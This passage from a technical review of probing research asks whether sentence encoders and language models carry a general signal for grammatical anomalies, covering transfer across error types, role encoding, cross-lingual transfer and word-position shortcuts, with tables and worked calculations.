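The scores appear to be macro-averaged F1, the average of two per-label scores that each account for the probe's false alarms and misses. On balanced data, a probe that always gives the same answer gets 0.33, not 0.5. RoBERTa's first-token vectors score about 0.33 on many of the agreement tasks, so the probe probably learned nothing on those tasks, rather than ranking sentences in reverse.

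DeBERTa and ELECTRA do best, most clearly when a distracting noun separates subject and verb. Nastase and Merlo describe ELECTRA as the only one of the four models trained to detect replaced words, but the version of DeBERTa they used, v3, was also trained this way. The pattern therefore fits the idea that this training makes errors easier to read from the embedding. It does not prove the idea, because the BERT and RoBERTa tested are multilingual models, while the other two are English models. For the same reason, the BERT and RoBERTa scores can't be compared with those of the larger English versions from 2021. Isolating the effect of the training task would require models that have the same architecture, size and training text and differ only in that task.

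### Encoders trained on two languages

Wu and Ettinger tested the effect of a second language with three versions of the general-purpose Universal Sentence Encoder. One handles only English, and the other two also learned to relate English to French or to German. The scores are the hidden-layer classifier's accuracies in percent.

| Perturbation | English only | English and French | English and German |
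|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mod-Noun | 54.9 | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| Verb-Ob | 63.2 | 66.2 | 66.3 |
| SubN-ObN | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.6 |
| Agree-Shift | 56.1 | 61.7 | 61.3 |

The largest improvement is on Agree-Shift. The English version scores no better there than the baseline of averaged word vectors (56.5%), so its score is no evidence that it encodes anything about agreement beyond the verb forms themselves. The two bilingual versions exceed the baseline by about five points. Wu and Ettinger suggest that relating two languages may require the encoder to represent word order and agreement more explicitly, but adds no knowledge of which subjects and objects are typical for a verb.

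If exposure to another word order makes English errors harder to detect, the effect is smaller than the benefit of bilingual training in these encoders. On Mod-Noun, the French version scores 1.6 points below the German one, perhaps because German, like English, puts adjectives before nouns, but it still scores above the English one. On Verb-Ob, the German version does no worse than the French one, even though German puts the verb last in subordinate clauses. All three are weak detectors, however, with Verb-Ob scores more than 20 points below that of Skip-thoughts, and a stronger multilingual encoder might behave differently.

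### Word order, agreement and roles in newer models

A search for the names of the four tasks found no published rerun on current embedding models, so it is unknown whether such a model would beat RoBERTa's 85.9% on SubN-ObN or its 92.3% on Agree-Shift. Wang and colleagues, as well as Li and Kim, found that linear probes separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in recent language models, but those models were not built to produce sentence embeddings. The closest recent evidence on embedding models concerns roles, or who did what to whom.

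*ALEE* includes pairs of sentences in which the participants swap roles. Across its three datasets, embedding models found negation the easiest change to detect. Role swaps were harder, about as hard as replacing a word with its opposite or with a more general term, and every model failed on some pairs. Two multilingual models, Multilingual E5-instruct and LaBSE, ranked at or near the top. LaBSE was trained to distinguish a sentence's translation from close but wrong candidates, which may have helped it preserve such differences.

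Models can appear to encode little role information when judged by the similarity of their embeddings. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with the reversed "The author saved the lawyer" and with the passive "The author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps the original meaning. The study tested BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon on 94 such sets. In all four models, the original was closer to the reversed sentence than to the passive one. People who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the passive to be more similar.

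This shows that sentence structure affects the vectors more than roles do, but a small part of a vector can still encode the roles. Nastase and Merlo found that similarity between vectors is a poor guide to what a probe can extract from them. ELECTRA's averaged and first-token vectors for the same sentences are almost at right angles, yet they yield similar scores on grammatical tasks.

Denning and colleagues therefore also trained linear classifiers to decide whether two sentences assigned the roles in the same way. They used 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man", and tested each classifier on two constructions left out of its training data. They found little evidence of role information in the hidden units, but some of BERT's attention heads, which weigh the connections between words, did capture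 it.

The negative result is weaker than it looks, because the classifier received the difference between the two sentence vectors. Suppose one coordinate is 1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. The difference is then 0 for two sentences with the same roles, and 2 or −2 for two with opposite roles, depending on which sentence comes first. No single cut-off separates 0 from both 2 and −2, so a linear classifier would fail even though a probe on single sentences could recover the roles perfectly.

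#### Rebuilding an embedding from its parts

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, took a more constructive approach. They tried to rebuild the embeddings of simple sentences from pairs of a word (the "filler") and its role. For "the actor will see the chef", the pairs are actor–subject, see–verb and chef–object. Each word has a vector f and each role a vector r, and the approximation of the embedding h is

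h ≈ W · vec(f_actor ⊗ r_subject + f_see ⊗ r_verb + f_chef ⊗ r_object) + b

The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, which multiplies every coordinate of one vector by every coordinate of the other and arranges the results in a grid. Then vec flattens the grid into a list, and W and b convert the list into a vector the same size as the embedding.

A small example shows why this preserves roles and averaging does not. Let actor be (1, 2), chef (3, 1), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1), and leave the verb aside. When the actor is the subject and the chef is the object, the grid has the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). When they swap roles, the rows are (3, 1) and (1, 2). The two word vectors sum to (4, 3) in both cases, so their average is also the same.

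Zhang and McCoy combined 77 occupations and five verbs into 29,645 sentences of this form. They kept each embedding model frozen and fitted the word vectors, role vectors, W and b to its embeddings. On new sentences, the reconstruction explained 94% of the variance in the embeddings of ModernBERT, 92% for EmbeddingGemma and 90% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. They also left out seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects during fitting. On sentences with these unseen combinations of noun and role, the reconstruction explained 95% of the variance on average, compared with 97% on ordinary test sentences from the same experiment.

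Separate linear probes give clearer evidence that the embeddings contain roles than high explained variance does, since much of the variance could come from which words are present. The probes identified the subject or the object from among 77 occupations with 96.5% to 99.9% accuracy across the three embedding models. Someone who knew only which two nouns occurred would have to guess which was the subject and would be right about half the time.

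These embeddings therefore distinguish an actor who sees a chef from a chef who sees an actor. It is less certain whether they represent roles more abstractly, because every sentence follows one template, with the subject first, and a probe for "the first noun" would score just as well. The sentences also contain no anomalies. Zhang and McCoy chose verbs for which any of the occupations is a reasonable subject or object, so the results don't show whether an embedding registers an unlikely assignment of roles.

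Their formula does suggest how a linear probe could solve SubN-ObN without much knowledge of events. If an embedding has this form, the probe's weighted sum splits into separate contributions from the subject, the verb and the object. Let a(X) be the contribution of noun X as subject and d(X) its contribution as object. Swapping X and Y then lowers the score by

[a(X) − d(X)] − [a(Y) − d(Y)]

The score difference no longer depends on the verb, only on how typical each noun is as a subject rather than an object. If this value is 2 for "man" and −1 for "bike", the normal sentence scores 3 higher than the swapped one, whether the verb is "rides", "buys" or "repairs". A probe could therefore do well by learning that people tend to be subjects and things objects.

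The 6% to 10% of variance that the reconstruction misses could include information about particular combinations of noun and verb. A researcher could test this by running SubN-ObN on sentences in which both nouns denote people and only the verb makes one noun the more likely subject, as in "The doctor cured the patient". Each noun should appear equally often as subject and as object in the normal sentences, so that a preference for typical subjects would no longer help the classifier.

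## Testing transfer to unseen kinds of anomaly

BERT's 93.6% on Verb-Ob may come from a rule specific to that anomaly. Many of the perturbed sentences end in a verb, as "A man wearing a yellow scarf a bike rides" does, so a classifier could score well by treating a final verb as a sign of an anomaly. That rule would miss the agreement error in "A man ride a bike". Researchers can check for this by training the classifier on one kind of anomaly and testing it on another. A classifier that relies on final verbs should fall to chance on Agree-Shift, whereas one that uses a general anomaly signal should still detect many of the errors.

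### How a general signal can go unnoticed

An embedding may contain both kinds of information. Suppose it has three coordinates. The first rises by 2 when an adjective follows its noun, the second rises by 2 when a verb follows its object, and the third rises by 1 for any error. A mass-mean probe fitted to normal and Mod-Noun sentences then has the direction θ = (−2, 0, −1), and after centring it gives these scores:

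| Sentence | Embedding | Score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Normal | (0, 0, 0) | 2.5 | Normal |
| Mod-Noun | (2, 0, 1) | −2.5 | Perturbed |
| Verb-Ob | (0, 2, 1) | 1.5 | Normal |

The third coordinate lowers the score of the Verb-Ob sentence, but not below the cut-off of zero. Accuracy on Verb-Ob is therefore 50%, although the probe ranks every normal sentence above every perturbed one and has an AUC of 1. Without the third coordinate, the normal and Verb-Ob sentences would get the same score and the AUC would be 0.5. Transfer accuracy can miss a general signal that AUC detects, so a study should report both.

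Good transfer can also mislead, because two kinds of error may share a cue that is narrower than a general signal of anomaly. BShift and Mod-Noun both swap neighbouring words, so a classifier that detects unusual word pairs could do well on both and still miss every agreement error. The best evidence for a general signal is transfer between kinds of error that have as little in common as possible.

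### Transfer between the 2021 perturbations

Wu and Ettinger trained classifiers on each of their four tasks, on the three corruption tasks of Conneau and colleagues, and on CoLA, then tested every classifier on their own four tasks. For most encoders, accuracy dropped to about chance when the training and test anomalies differed. With BERT and RoBERTa, accuracy stayed clearly above chance on all four tasks, whichever anomaly the classifier had been trained on.

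Their appendix gives scores for classifiers trained on three anomalies at once, and the difference between each score and the best score from training on a single anomaly. Subtracting that difference gives the best single-anomaly scores, in percent. RoBERTa is not in the appendix table.

| Tested on | InferSent | Skip-thoughts | GenSen | BERT | BERT, trained on the same anomaly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
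| Mod-Noun | 50.0 | 54.1 | 57.3 | 74.1 | 83.5 |
| Verb-Ob | 54.6 | 57.0 | 58.2 | 84.5 | 93.6 |
| SubN-ObN | 50.4 | 51.8 | 53.2 | 72.5 | 81.2 |
| Agree-Shift | 54.4 | 55.3 | 53.3 | 70.3 | 87.5 |

GenSen and BERT detect misplaced modifiers about equally well when the classifier trains on that task (80.1% and 83.5%). When it trains on another anomaly, GenSen falls to 57.3% and BERT only to 74.1%. GenSen keeps 24% of its advantage over guessing, and BERT keeps 72%. Two encoders can therefore have similar detection scores but differ greatly in how general the signal is.

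The recurrent encoder GenSen scores 58.2% on Verb-Ob, about 15 standard errors above chance (50%), so its embeddings contain some information that carries over from one anomaly to another. But the effect is small, and the score reported for each task is the best from three training sources.

BERT loses about nine points on each reordering task and 17 on Agree-Shift. One likely reason is that the three reordering tasks resemble each other more than any of them resembles an agreement error, which leaves every word in its place. Imbalances among verb forms may also raise the Agree-Shift score under ordinary training. Averaged word vectors score 56.5% on Agree-Shift with ordinary training but exactly 50% after training on the reordering tasks, because the classifier can't learn which verb forms suggest an error from sentences that were only reordered. BERT's score of 70.3% after training on the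 reordering tasks therefore can't come from these imbalances.

Wu and Ettinger find that Verb-Ob is easier to detect than Mod-Noun but often less useful as training for other anomalies, though they do not settle on a cause. Verb-Ob may have a strong cue of its own, such as a verb at the end of the sentence. A classifier that can sort its training sentences by that cue would gain little accuracy from a weaker, more general signal. In BERT and RoBERTa, classifiers trained on different anomalies also wrongly flag some of the same ordinary sentences, which likewise suggests that these encoders contain both general and anomaly-specific information.

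### Training on BShift, CoLA or a mixture

Of the three tasks from Conneau and colleagues, BShift most often transferred best, especially to Mod-Noun and Verb-Ob. The next table gives the highest score from any of the three, again calculated from the appendix.

| Tested on | InferSent | Skip-thoughts | GenSen | BERT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mod-Noun | 50.9 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
| Verb-Ob | 52.5 | 62.8 | 63.6 | 78.8 |
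| SubN-ObN | 51.3 | 52.2 | 52.4 | 70.1 |
| Agree-Shift | 50.4 | 50.8 | 52.4 | 63.9 |

Skip-thoughts and GenSen exceed 60% on the two tasks that swap adjacent parts of a phrase, but score near chance on the other two. A cue for disturbed local word order would produce this pattern, and Wu and Ettinger note that BShift should transfer somewhat even if the embedding has no general signal of anomaly. BERT's 70.1% on SubN-ObN is harder to explain this way, because the two swapped nouns are usually far apart.

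CoLA transferred about as well as the tasks of Conneau and colleagues, and sometimes better, although it has only 10,657 sentences and each of those tasks has 100,000 for training. This is probably because CoLA's errors are more varied. Warstadt and colleagues point out that one acceptability classifier can learn to identify many unrelated contrasts. A cue for one construction helps with only a few of CoLA's sentences, so a classifier gains more from any signal that the errors share, if the embedding contains one.

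Training on a mixture of artificial anomalies mostly didn't improve transfer, although the above suggests that it should. Wu and Ettinger trained on three of their four anomalies and tested on the fourth. Compared with the best single source, BERT's accuracy changed by −0.1 points on Mod-Noun, −0.9 on Verb-Ob, +0.1 on SubN-ObN and +0.9 on Agree-Shift. When they mixed SOMO, BShift and CoordInv instead, its accuracy fell by between 0.8 and 5.1 points.

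Wu and Ettinger conclude that the classifiers were still fitting properties of the individual anomalies. A network with 512 hidden units can easily learn three separate cues, none of which needs to work on a fourth kind of error. The mixtures were also at a disadvantage because the total number of training sentences stayed the same, so each anomaly supplied only a share of them, and because each mixture had to beat the best of its three components, not their average. In the second mixture, the CoordInv sentences are grammatical and only slightly awkward, so they probably taught the classifier little about errors. Skip-thoughts gained the most, rising six points to 63.0% on Verb-Ob.

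Wu and Ettinger also suggest that the English-only version of the Universal Sentence Encoder may encode anomalies in a more general form than its bilingual versions, but the evidence is thin. After mixed training on their own tasks, the English version leads by at most 1.4 points on the three reordering tasks and trails on Agree-Shift, and all scores are below 55%.

### From random damage to linguists' examples

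Wang and colleagues tested transfer between much less similar kinds of anomaly. They trained on ordinary text that had been crudely altered at random and tested on sentences that linguists had written or designed to break particular rules.

They took 50,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal portion of the Penn Treebank and from books in Project Gutenberg. Each sentence was assigned one of three corruptions:

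- Insertion adds one to five random words at random places.
- Deletion removes one to five random words.
- Local shuffling rearranges five neighbouring tokens.

For example, deletion turns "They allowed this country to be credible" into "They allowed to be credible". Wang and colleagues excluded sentences too short for their assigned corruption. Their probe was a logistic regression on the last token's vector. They applied it to six language models, two each from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They trained it on 80% of the data and used the other 20% to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty, so the benchmarks did not influence these choices.

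The tests were BLiMP, CoLA and SyntaxGym, a collection of 2,412 sentences in groups that vary a few features at a time. One group includes "The farmer near the clerks knows many people" and the same sentence with "know". For comparison, Wang and colleagues scored every sentence by its string probability, using the average log probability per token to avoid penalizing long sentences.

The probe did better than string probability on all three benchmarks. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the models with the smallest and largest gains.

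| Benchmark and measure | OLMo-3-7B, probability | OLMo-3-7B, probe | Gemma-2-9B, probability | Gemma-2-9B, probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BLiMP, pair accuracy | 0.79–0.80 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| BLiMP, AUC | 0.61–0.62 | 0.71–0.72 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.68–0.70 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.79–0.81 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.52–0.56 | 0.55–0.60 | 0.49–0.54 | 0.67–0.71 |

On BLiMP, the probe's advantage is larger for AUC than for pair accuracy, as expected, because string probability works poorly on unpaired sentences. For OLMo-3-7B, the intervals on SyntaxGym overlap, so the probe's advantage there is uncertain.

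Transfer also worked in the other direction, and much better. Probes trained on BLiMP separated the randomly damaged sentences from the originals with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98 in all six models. The difference is probably due to the size of the errors. "They had to Krenz do it" is far more damaged than a sentence with one wrong verb ending, so a probe that can detect the subtle error can easily detect the crude one. A high score on crude errors is therefore weak evidence that a probe will detect subtle ones.

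#### Agreement, argument structure and ellipsis

None of the three corruptions targets agreement, although a deletion can accidentally cause an agreement error. The probes still did well on BLiMP's agreement sets. The ranges below cover all six models.

| Phenomenon in BLiMP | Pair accuracy, probability | Pair accuracy, probe | AUC, probability | AUC, probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.79–0.88 | 0.88–0.97 | 0.60–0.64 | 0.76–0.86 |
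| Determiner-noun agreement ("this dogs") | 0.91–0.93 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.81–0.97 |
| Argument structure | 0.65–0.73 | 0.79–0.85 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.74–0.80 |
| Quantifiers | 0.62–0.76 | 0.70–0.84 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.63–0.70 |
| Ellipsis (omission of words a reader can supply) | 0.82–0.89 | 0.71–0.78 | 0.59–0.63 | 0.63–0.69 |

The probe beats string probability on argument structure in every model by both measures. The argument structure sets mostly concern what a verb allows, such as whether it can take an object, so the result does not show that a probe would detect the swapped nouns of SubN-ObN.

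Ellipsis is the clearest exception. String probability gives better pair accuracy than the probe in all six models, by 6 to 16 points, and the probe's AUC is below 0.70. A probe trained on randomly damaged sentences therefore detects violations of some rules of English much better than others, and an average over BLiMP hides this difference.

### A grid of 1,600 combinations

Li and Kim asked more directly whether a probe for one grammatical error also detects another. They studied 25 language models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen3 families, using mass-mean probes on the last layer. All the models assign higher string probability to the grammatical sentence in a BLiMP pair more often than chance.

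In a first experiment, they fitted the probe to LI-Adger, the collection of examples from linguistics, and tested it on each of BLiMP's 67 sets. They counted a probe as successful if, over 100 runs, it beat the null probe significantly and by at least five percentage points. The probe succeeded on 63 sets with the largest model, Qwen3-14B, on nine with the smallest, Pythia-14M, and on at least 27 with every other model.

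LI-Adger mixes many kinds of error, so this result can't show which ones share a signal. For the second experiment, Li and Kim used the 40 BLiMP sets annotated with the word at which the error becomes clear. They fitted a probe to 1,600 sentences from one set and tested it on all 40, using held-out sentences from the training set. They repeated this for every set, giving 40 × 40 = 1,600 combinations of training and test sets for each model.

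At the final punctuation mark, probes succeeded in 7.8% of combinations with Pythia-14M and 94.4% with Llama-3.1-8B. Model size accounted for 59% of the variation between models, but the families also differ in training data. Larger models do not always give a better signal. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B had higher AUCs than OLMo-3-7B on all three English benchmarks.

#### How much depends on the phenomenon

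Li and Kim removed from the grid all combinations within a single broader BLiMP phenomenon, such as subject-verb agreement. This lowered the success rate by only 2.2 points on average, whereas few successes would have remained if probes worked only within one phenomenon. Li and Kim conclude that the signal is general across phenomena.

The signal is less uniform than the small drop suggests. Going by their list of sets, only 212 of the 1,600 combinations stay within one phenomenon, so removing them could not change the average much. Given the mean success rate of 55.9%, a drop of 2.2 points implies that roughly 70% of probes succeeded within a phenomenon and 54% across phenomena. Transfer between phenomena is common, but a shared phenomenon helps considerably.

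Probes were also 6.6 points more accurate on average when tested on the phenomenon they were fitted to than on other phenomena. The difference was largest in small and medium-sized models, so the stronger signals in larger models also depend less on the type of error.

Some phenomena in the grid are closely related. BLiMP separates subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement, and agreement between a pronoun such as "themselves" and its antecedent, but a probe that detects mismatched number might work on all three. However, only 152 of the 1,388 combinations that pair different phenomena are of this kind, too few to account for the wide transfer in the best models.

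The sets may also resemble each other in length or vocabulary. Li and Kim found that probes transferred better between sets with similar sentences. When they removed the estimated effect of sentence length, shared words and similarity between vectors, accuracy remained well above that of the null probes.

#### Success at 67% accuracy

A probe can count as successful with only 55% accuracy, because the null probe scores about 50% on a balanced test set and the required margin is five points. A success rate of 94% therefore does not mean that a probe labels 94% of sentences correctly. With 100 runs, even a small difference is often statistically significant, so the main requirement is the five-point margin.

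In the five models with the strongest signals, successful English probes had a mean accuracy of 66.6%, with model means ranging from 65.0% to 68.8%. This is good evidence of a shared direction in the embeddings, but a probe that misclassifies about one sentence in three would be a poor grammar checker.

A different probe might be more accurate. Li and Kim deliberately used a simple classifier and did not search for the best layer, which they say is why their scores are generally lower than those of Wang and colleagues. A mass-mean probe can also have the right direction but a cut-off that suits only the errors it was fitted to, as in the example with three coordinates.

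### Transfer to other languages

The most demanding transfer test changes the language as well as the error. Wang and colleagues applied their English-trained probes, without further training, to acceptability benchmarks in six other languages. They left out the OLMo models, which have limited multilingual abilities. The table shows the AUC for the smallest and largest of the four remaining models.

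| Language | Llama-3.2-1B, probability | Llama-3.2-1B, probe | Gemma-2-9B, probability | Gemma-2-9B, probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Swedish | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

With Gemma-2-9B, transfer is substantial even to Japanese and Chinese. With Llama-3.2-1B, the probe barely improves on string probability except in Swedish and Russian, and the Russian baseline is easy to beat because string probability does worse than guessing there. The Swedish score may benefit from the similarity between the errors in the Swedish benchmark, ScaLA, and those in the English training data. ScaLA consists of ordinary sentences in which a program has deleted a word or swapped two neighbouring words.

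The advantage also depends on the measure. On Dutch minimal pairs, string probability was more accurate than the probe in all four models, with accuracies of 0.75 to 0.86 against the probe's 0.69 to 0.84. On Chinese pairs, the probe was more accurate in all four.

Wang and colleagues then trained probes on the benchmarks of the other six languages and tested each probe on the remaining five, using Llama-3.2-1B. AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.60. Wang and colleagues suggest that English, which dominates the training text of such models, also dominates their internal representations. But the English probe was trained on a large set of randomly damaged sentences, and the others on benchmarks of varying size and kind. The Swedish probe, also trained on randomly damaged sentences, scored 0.59 on Italian and 0.56 on Chinese, close to the English probe's 0.59 and 0.57. To isolate the effect of language,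 a researcher would have to corrupt the same amount of text in every language by the same rules.

#### Grammatical contrasts in five more languages

Li and Kim tested German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese with five models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-7B and OLMo-2-7B. They fitted probes to some grammatical contrasts in a language and tested them on other contrasts in the same language. Successful probes had a mean accuracy of 61.4%, about five points lower than in English. Probes succeeded even with the OLMo models, whose developers did not set out to train them on these languages.

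Li and Kim then fitted probes only to English contrasts and tested them on the other languages. The success rate fell slightly in the two Llama models and drastically in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Li and Kim link good transfer to explicit multilingual training, as in Llama. Qwen3-4B does not fit that explanation well, because its developers also trained it on many languages. Multilingual training may therefore give a model signals in several languages without making them point in the same direction.

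#### Does transfer fall with distance between languages?

Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, tested whether probes for agreement errors transfer better between similar languages. The test used MultiBLiMP sentence pairs in 17 languages and the multilingual model XGLM-1.7B. Rahbar trained one linear probe per language on the middle-layer vector at the verb and applied it to the other 16 languages, which gave 272 ordered language pairs.

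Transfer accuracy fell as the syntactic distance between two languages grew, with a correlation of −0.66. But in four languages, the probe did no better than guessing even on the language it was trained on (37.5% accuracy in Hindi, 43.3% in Urdu, 49.3% in Turkish and 49.7% in Arabic), so it had nothing to transfer. These four are also among the five languages most distant from the rest of the sample.

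Without these four, the correlation weakened to −0.47, with a bootstrap interval from −0.77 to +0.18. Failed probes may have caused the original trend, but dropping the most distant languages also narrows the range of distances, which weakens a correlation by itself. Rahbar concludes that this sample can't separate the two explanations. Studies of transfer between languages should first report each probe's accuracy on its own language.

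Work on the models' internal components gives an independent reason to expect similarity to have some effect. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) found that the components that handle agreement are partly shared across 29 languages, and that pairs of languages share the most when both mark agreement on the verb.

### Three standards of generality

Wu and Ettinger, Wang and colleagues, and Li and Kim all report general signals, but they don't mean the same thing by "general".

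| | Wu and Ettinger | Wang and colleagues | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Five sentence encoders from 2015 to 2019 | Six language models | 25 language models |
| Errors in training | Mostly one perturbation at a time | Random insertion, deletion and shuffling | One BLiMP set, or the mixed LI-Adger examples |
| Errors in the test | A different targeted perturbation | Many rules, from BLiMP, CoLA and SyntaxGym | Other BLiMP sets |
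| Standard for a general signal | Accuracy clearly above 50% | Better ranking of sentences than string probability | At least five points above a null probe |
| Sign of specific cues | BERT loses 9 to 17 points | Weak results on ellipsis and quantifiers | Higher accuracy within a phenomenon |

The same transfer score can count as success or failure depending on the standard. Wu and Ettinger saw little sign of generality in GenSen, but its best transfer scores, 57.3% on Mod-Noun and 58.2% on Verb-Ob, would meet Li and Kim's five-point margin. Many of the probes Li and Kim counted as successful would look unimpressive beside BERT's 84.5% on Verb-Ob. It is therefore safer to compare the accuracies than the labels each paper gives them.

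The tests also hold different things constant. Wu and Ettinger's four tasks all use sentences from MultiNLI, so a classifier is never tested on a new style of text. Li and Kim's grid uses only BLiMP, whose sentences come from one program and one vocabulary. Wang and colleagues changed the source of the text and the kind of error at once, so their positive result is the hardest to attribute to a shared artefact. None of these designs alone rules out that the probe responds to how improbable or implausible a sentence is. The two 2026 studies ran separate controls for this.

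A general signal can also come from several features rather than a single error detector. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal vectors into many features, to look for features that respond more strongly to ungrammatical sentences. They found none that was consistently shared across all of BLiMP's categories. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, found considerable overlap between the units for different kinds of agreement but little between those for many other phenomena. These findings are compatible with good transfer because a linear probe computes a weighted sum of many coordinates. If one group of features responds to agreement errors and misplaced words, and another to misplaced words and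 missing objects, the sum can detect all three kinds of error although no feature responds to all of them.

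## Checking for shortcuts based on word position

A probe that transfers from one anomaly to another may still rely on word position rather than on how words combine. The bag-of-words baseline can't detect this shortcut, so Wu and Ettinger ran two other checks on their probes.

### How position could give an error away

Suppose an encoder multiplies each word's vector by the word's relative position and adds up the results:

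h = Σ (i/n) vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the vector of the i-th word and n is the number of words. This embedding doesn't represent phrases or grammatical relations. But if one coordinate of the word vectors is 1 for present-tense verbs and 0 for everything else, that coordinate of h gives the relative position of the verb. In the bicycle sentence, "rides" is the seventh of nine words, so its relative position is 7/9, or 0.78. Other coordinates could do the same for adjectives or for words that denote people.

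| Perturbation | Word | Position in the original | Position after the change |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mod-Noun | yellow | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Verb-Ob | rides | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| SubN-ObN | man | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Agree-Shift | rides / ride | 0.78 | 0.78 |

A linear probe that flags every sentence with a verb position above 0.9 would flag the Verb-Ob version but not the original. A rule that words for people come early in a sentence would work for SubN-ObN. Position helps less with Mod-Noun, because adjectives occur all over a sentence and the swap moves them only slightly, and it can't help with Agree-Shift, which doesn't move any words. These rules would make many mistakes on real sentences, which often have several verbs and mention several people, but even a rough cue can get a probe above 50%.

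### False alarms on unaltered sentences

A probe that relies on a cue such as a final verb should also flag ordinary sentences with that cue. Wu and Ettinger tested this by running their trained BERT and RoBERTa probes on 10,000 unaltered sentences from the subject-number task of Conneau and colleagues and counting every "perturbed" classification as a false alarm. The table compares the false-alarm rates with each probe's overall error rate on its original test, where half the sentences were perturbed.

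| Probe | BERT, false alarms | BERT, errors in original test | RoBERTa, false alarms | RoBERTa, errors in original test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mod-Noun | 4.9% | 16.5% | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| Verb-Ob | 2.6% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| SubN-ObN | 4.8% | 18.8% | 7.8% | 14.1% |
| Agree-Shift | 32.0% | 12.5% | 22.1% | 7.7% |

The Agree-Shift probes make most of their errors on past-tense verbs, even in sentences as simple as "My brows went up." Past-tense verbs were rare in the training data because few of them show number, but they are common in the new sentences, which come from books. The probes had learned to separate correct from incorrect present-tense forms, so they had no good basis for classifying sentences without one. A fairer test of agreement would use only present-tense sentences.

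Wu and Ettinger take the low false-alarm rates of the three reordering probes as a sign that these probes respond to a fairly precise signal. Low rates alone don't show this, because a probe that labeled every sentence normal would raise no false alarms. The BERT probe for Mod-Noun misclassified 16.5% of its original test sentences but raised false alarms on only 4.9% of the new ones. Perhaps most of its earlier errors were missed anomalies, or perhaps the new sentences contain fewer of the structures that it tends to misclassify. To find out, a researcher would have to corrupt the new sentences as well and report how many of the anomalies the probe detects.

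The content of the false alarms is more informative than their number. Wu and Ettinger looked at sentences that only one of the probes had flagged and found a different pattern for each:

- The Mod-Noun probe tends to flag phrases that end in a modifier, such as "a lovely misty gray", or nouns with a description after them, such as "drawers below the table".
- The Verb-Ob probe flags sentences that end in a verb, such as "Slowly, the gatehouse rose", and sentences that begin with a phrase English normally puts later, such as "A satisfactory rate of exchange I feel".
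- The SubN-ObN probe flags sentences with unusual subjects, such as "bases" or "joint", as in "That joint will help you sleep."

These are the mistakes one would expect from probes that use the position of the verb or the typical roles of nouns. But the evidence is anecdotal, because Wu and Ettinger show only a few examples and don't count them. If 30% of the flagged sentences ended in a verb, for example, that would suggest the probes use verb position only if far fewer of the other sentences did, say 5%.

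### Do the probes flag the same sentences?

Probes that detect a general anomaly signal should flag the same odd sentences. Wu and Ettinger pooled all sentences flagged by at least one of the three reordering probes. With BERT, at least two probes flagged 28.6% of this pool, and all three flagged 7.3%. With RoBERTa, the figures were 35.6% and 9.6%.

The paper doesn't say how much overlap one would expect by chance, but its percentages are enough to work this out. BERT's three probes raised 490, 261 and 481 false alarms, or 1,232 in total. This total counts a sentence twice if two probes flagged it and three times if all three did. It therefore equals the size of the pool, U, plus the number of sentences with at least two flags, plus the number with three:

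1,232 = U × (1 + 0.286 + 0.073), so U ≈ 906

If the probes erred independently, the chance that all three flag the same sentence would be 0.049 × 0.0261 × 0.0481, or about 0.00006, which is less than one sentence in 10,000. The other entries in this table come from the same kind of calculation, and Wu and Ettinger do not report any of them.

| Sentences flagged by | BERT | BERT, if independent | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, if independent |
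|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At least one probe | 906 | 1,184 | 1,320 | 1,802 |
| At least two probes | 259 | 48 | 470 | 112 |
| All three probes | 66 | 0.6 | 127 | 2 |

The overlap is far too large to be a coincidence. Wu and Ettinger consider it consistent with a somewhat general signal and note that many of the shared false alarms have convoluted structures. One is a fragment, "Fireworks, animals woven of fire and women dancing with flames", and another contains a real grammatical error.

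But the overlap could also arise because some sentences are harder for every probe, perhaps those with unfamiliar vocabulary, missing punctuation or a literary style. If all false alarms fell on the same tenth of the sentences and the probes erred independently within that tenth, at least two probes would flag about 366 sentences, and all three would flag about 62, close to the 66 found with BERT.

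All three RoBERTa probes flagged "From inside that pyramid seventy centuries look out at us," but each may have responded to a different cue. The sentence starts with a phrase that would normally come later, which could trigger the Verb-Ob probe. The noun "pyramid" stands directly before the number "seventy", which might look like a misplaced modifier. The subject is also unusual, since centuries don't usually look at anyone. Three separate cues could produce the same result as one general signal. The comparison also leaves out the Agree-Shift probe, so at best it supports a signal common to different kinds of reordering.

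### Removing function words

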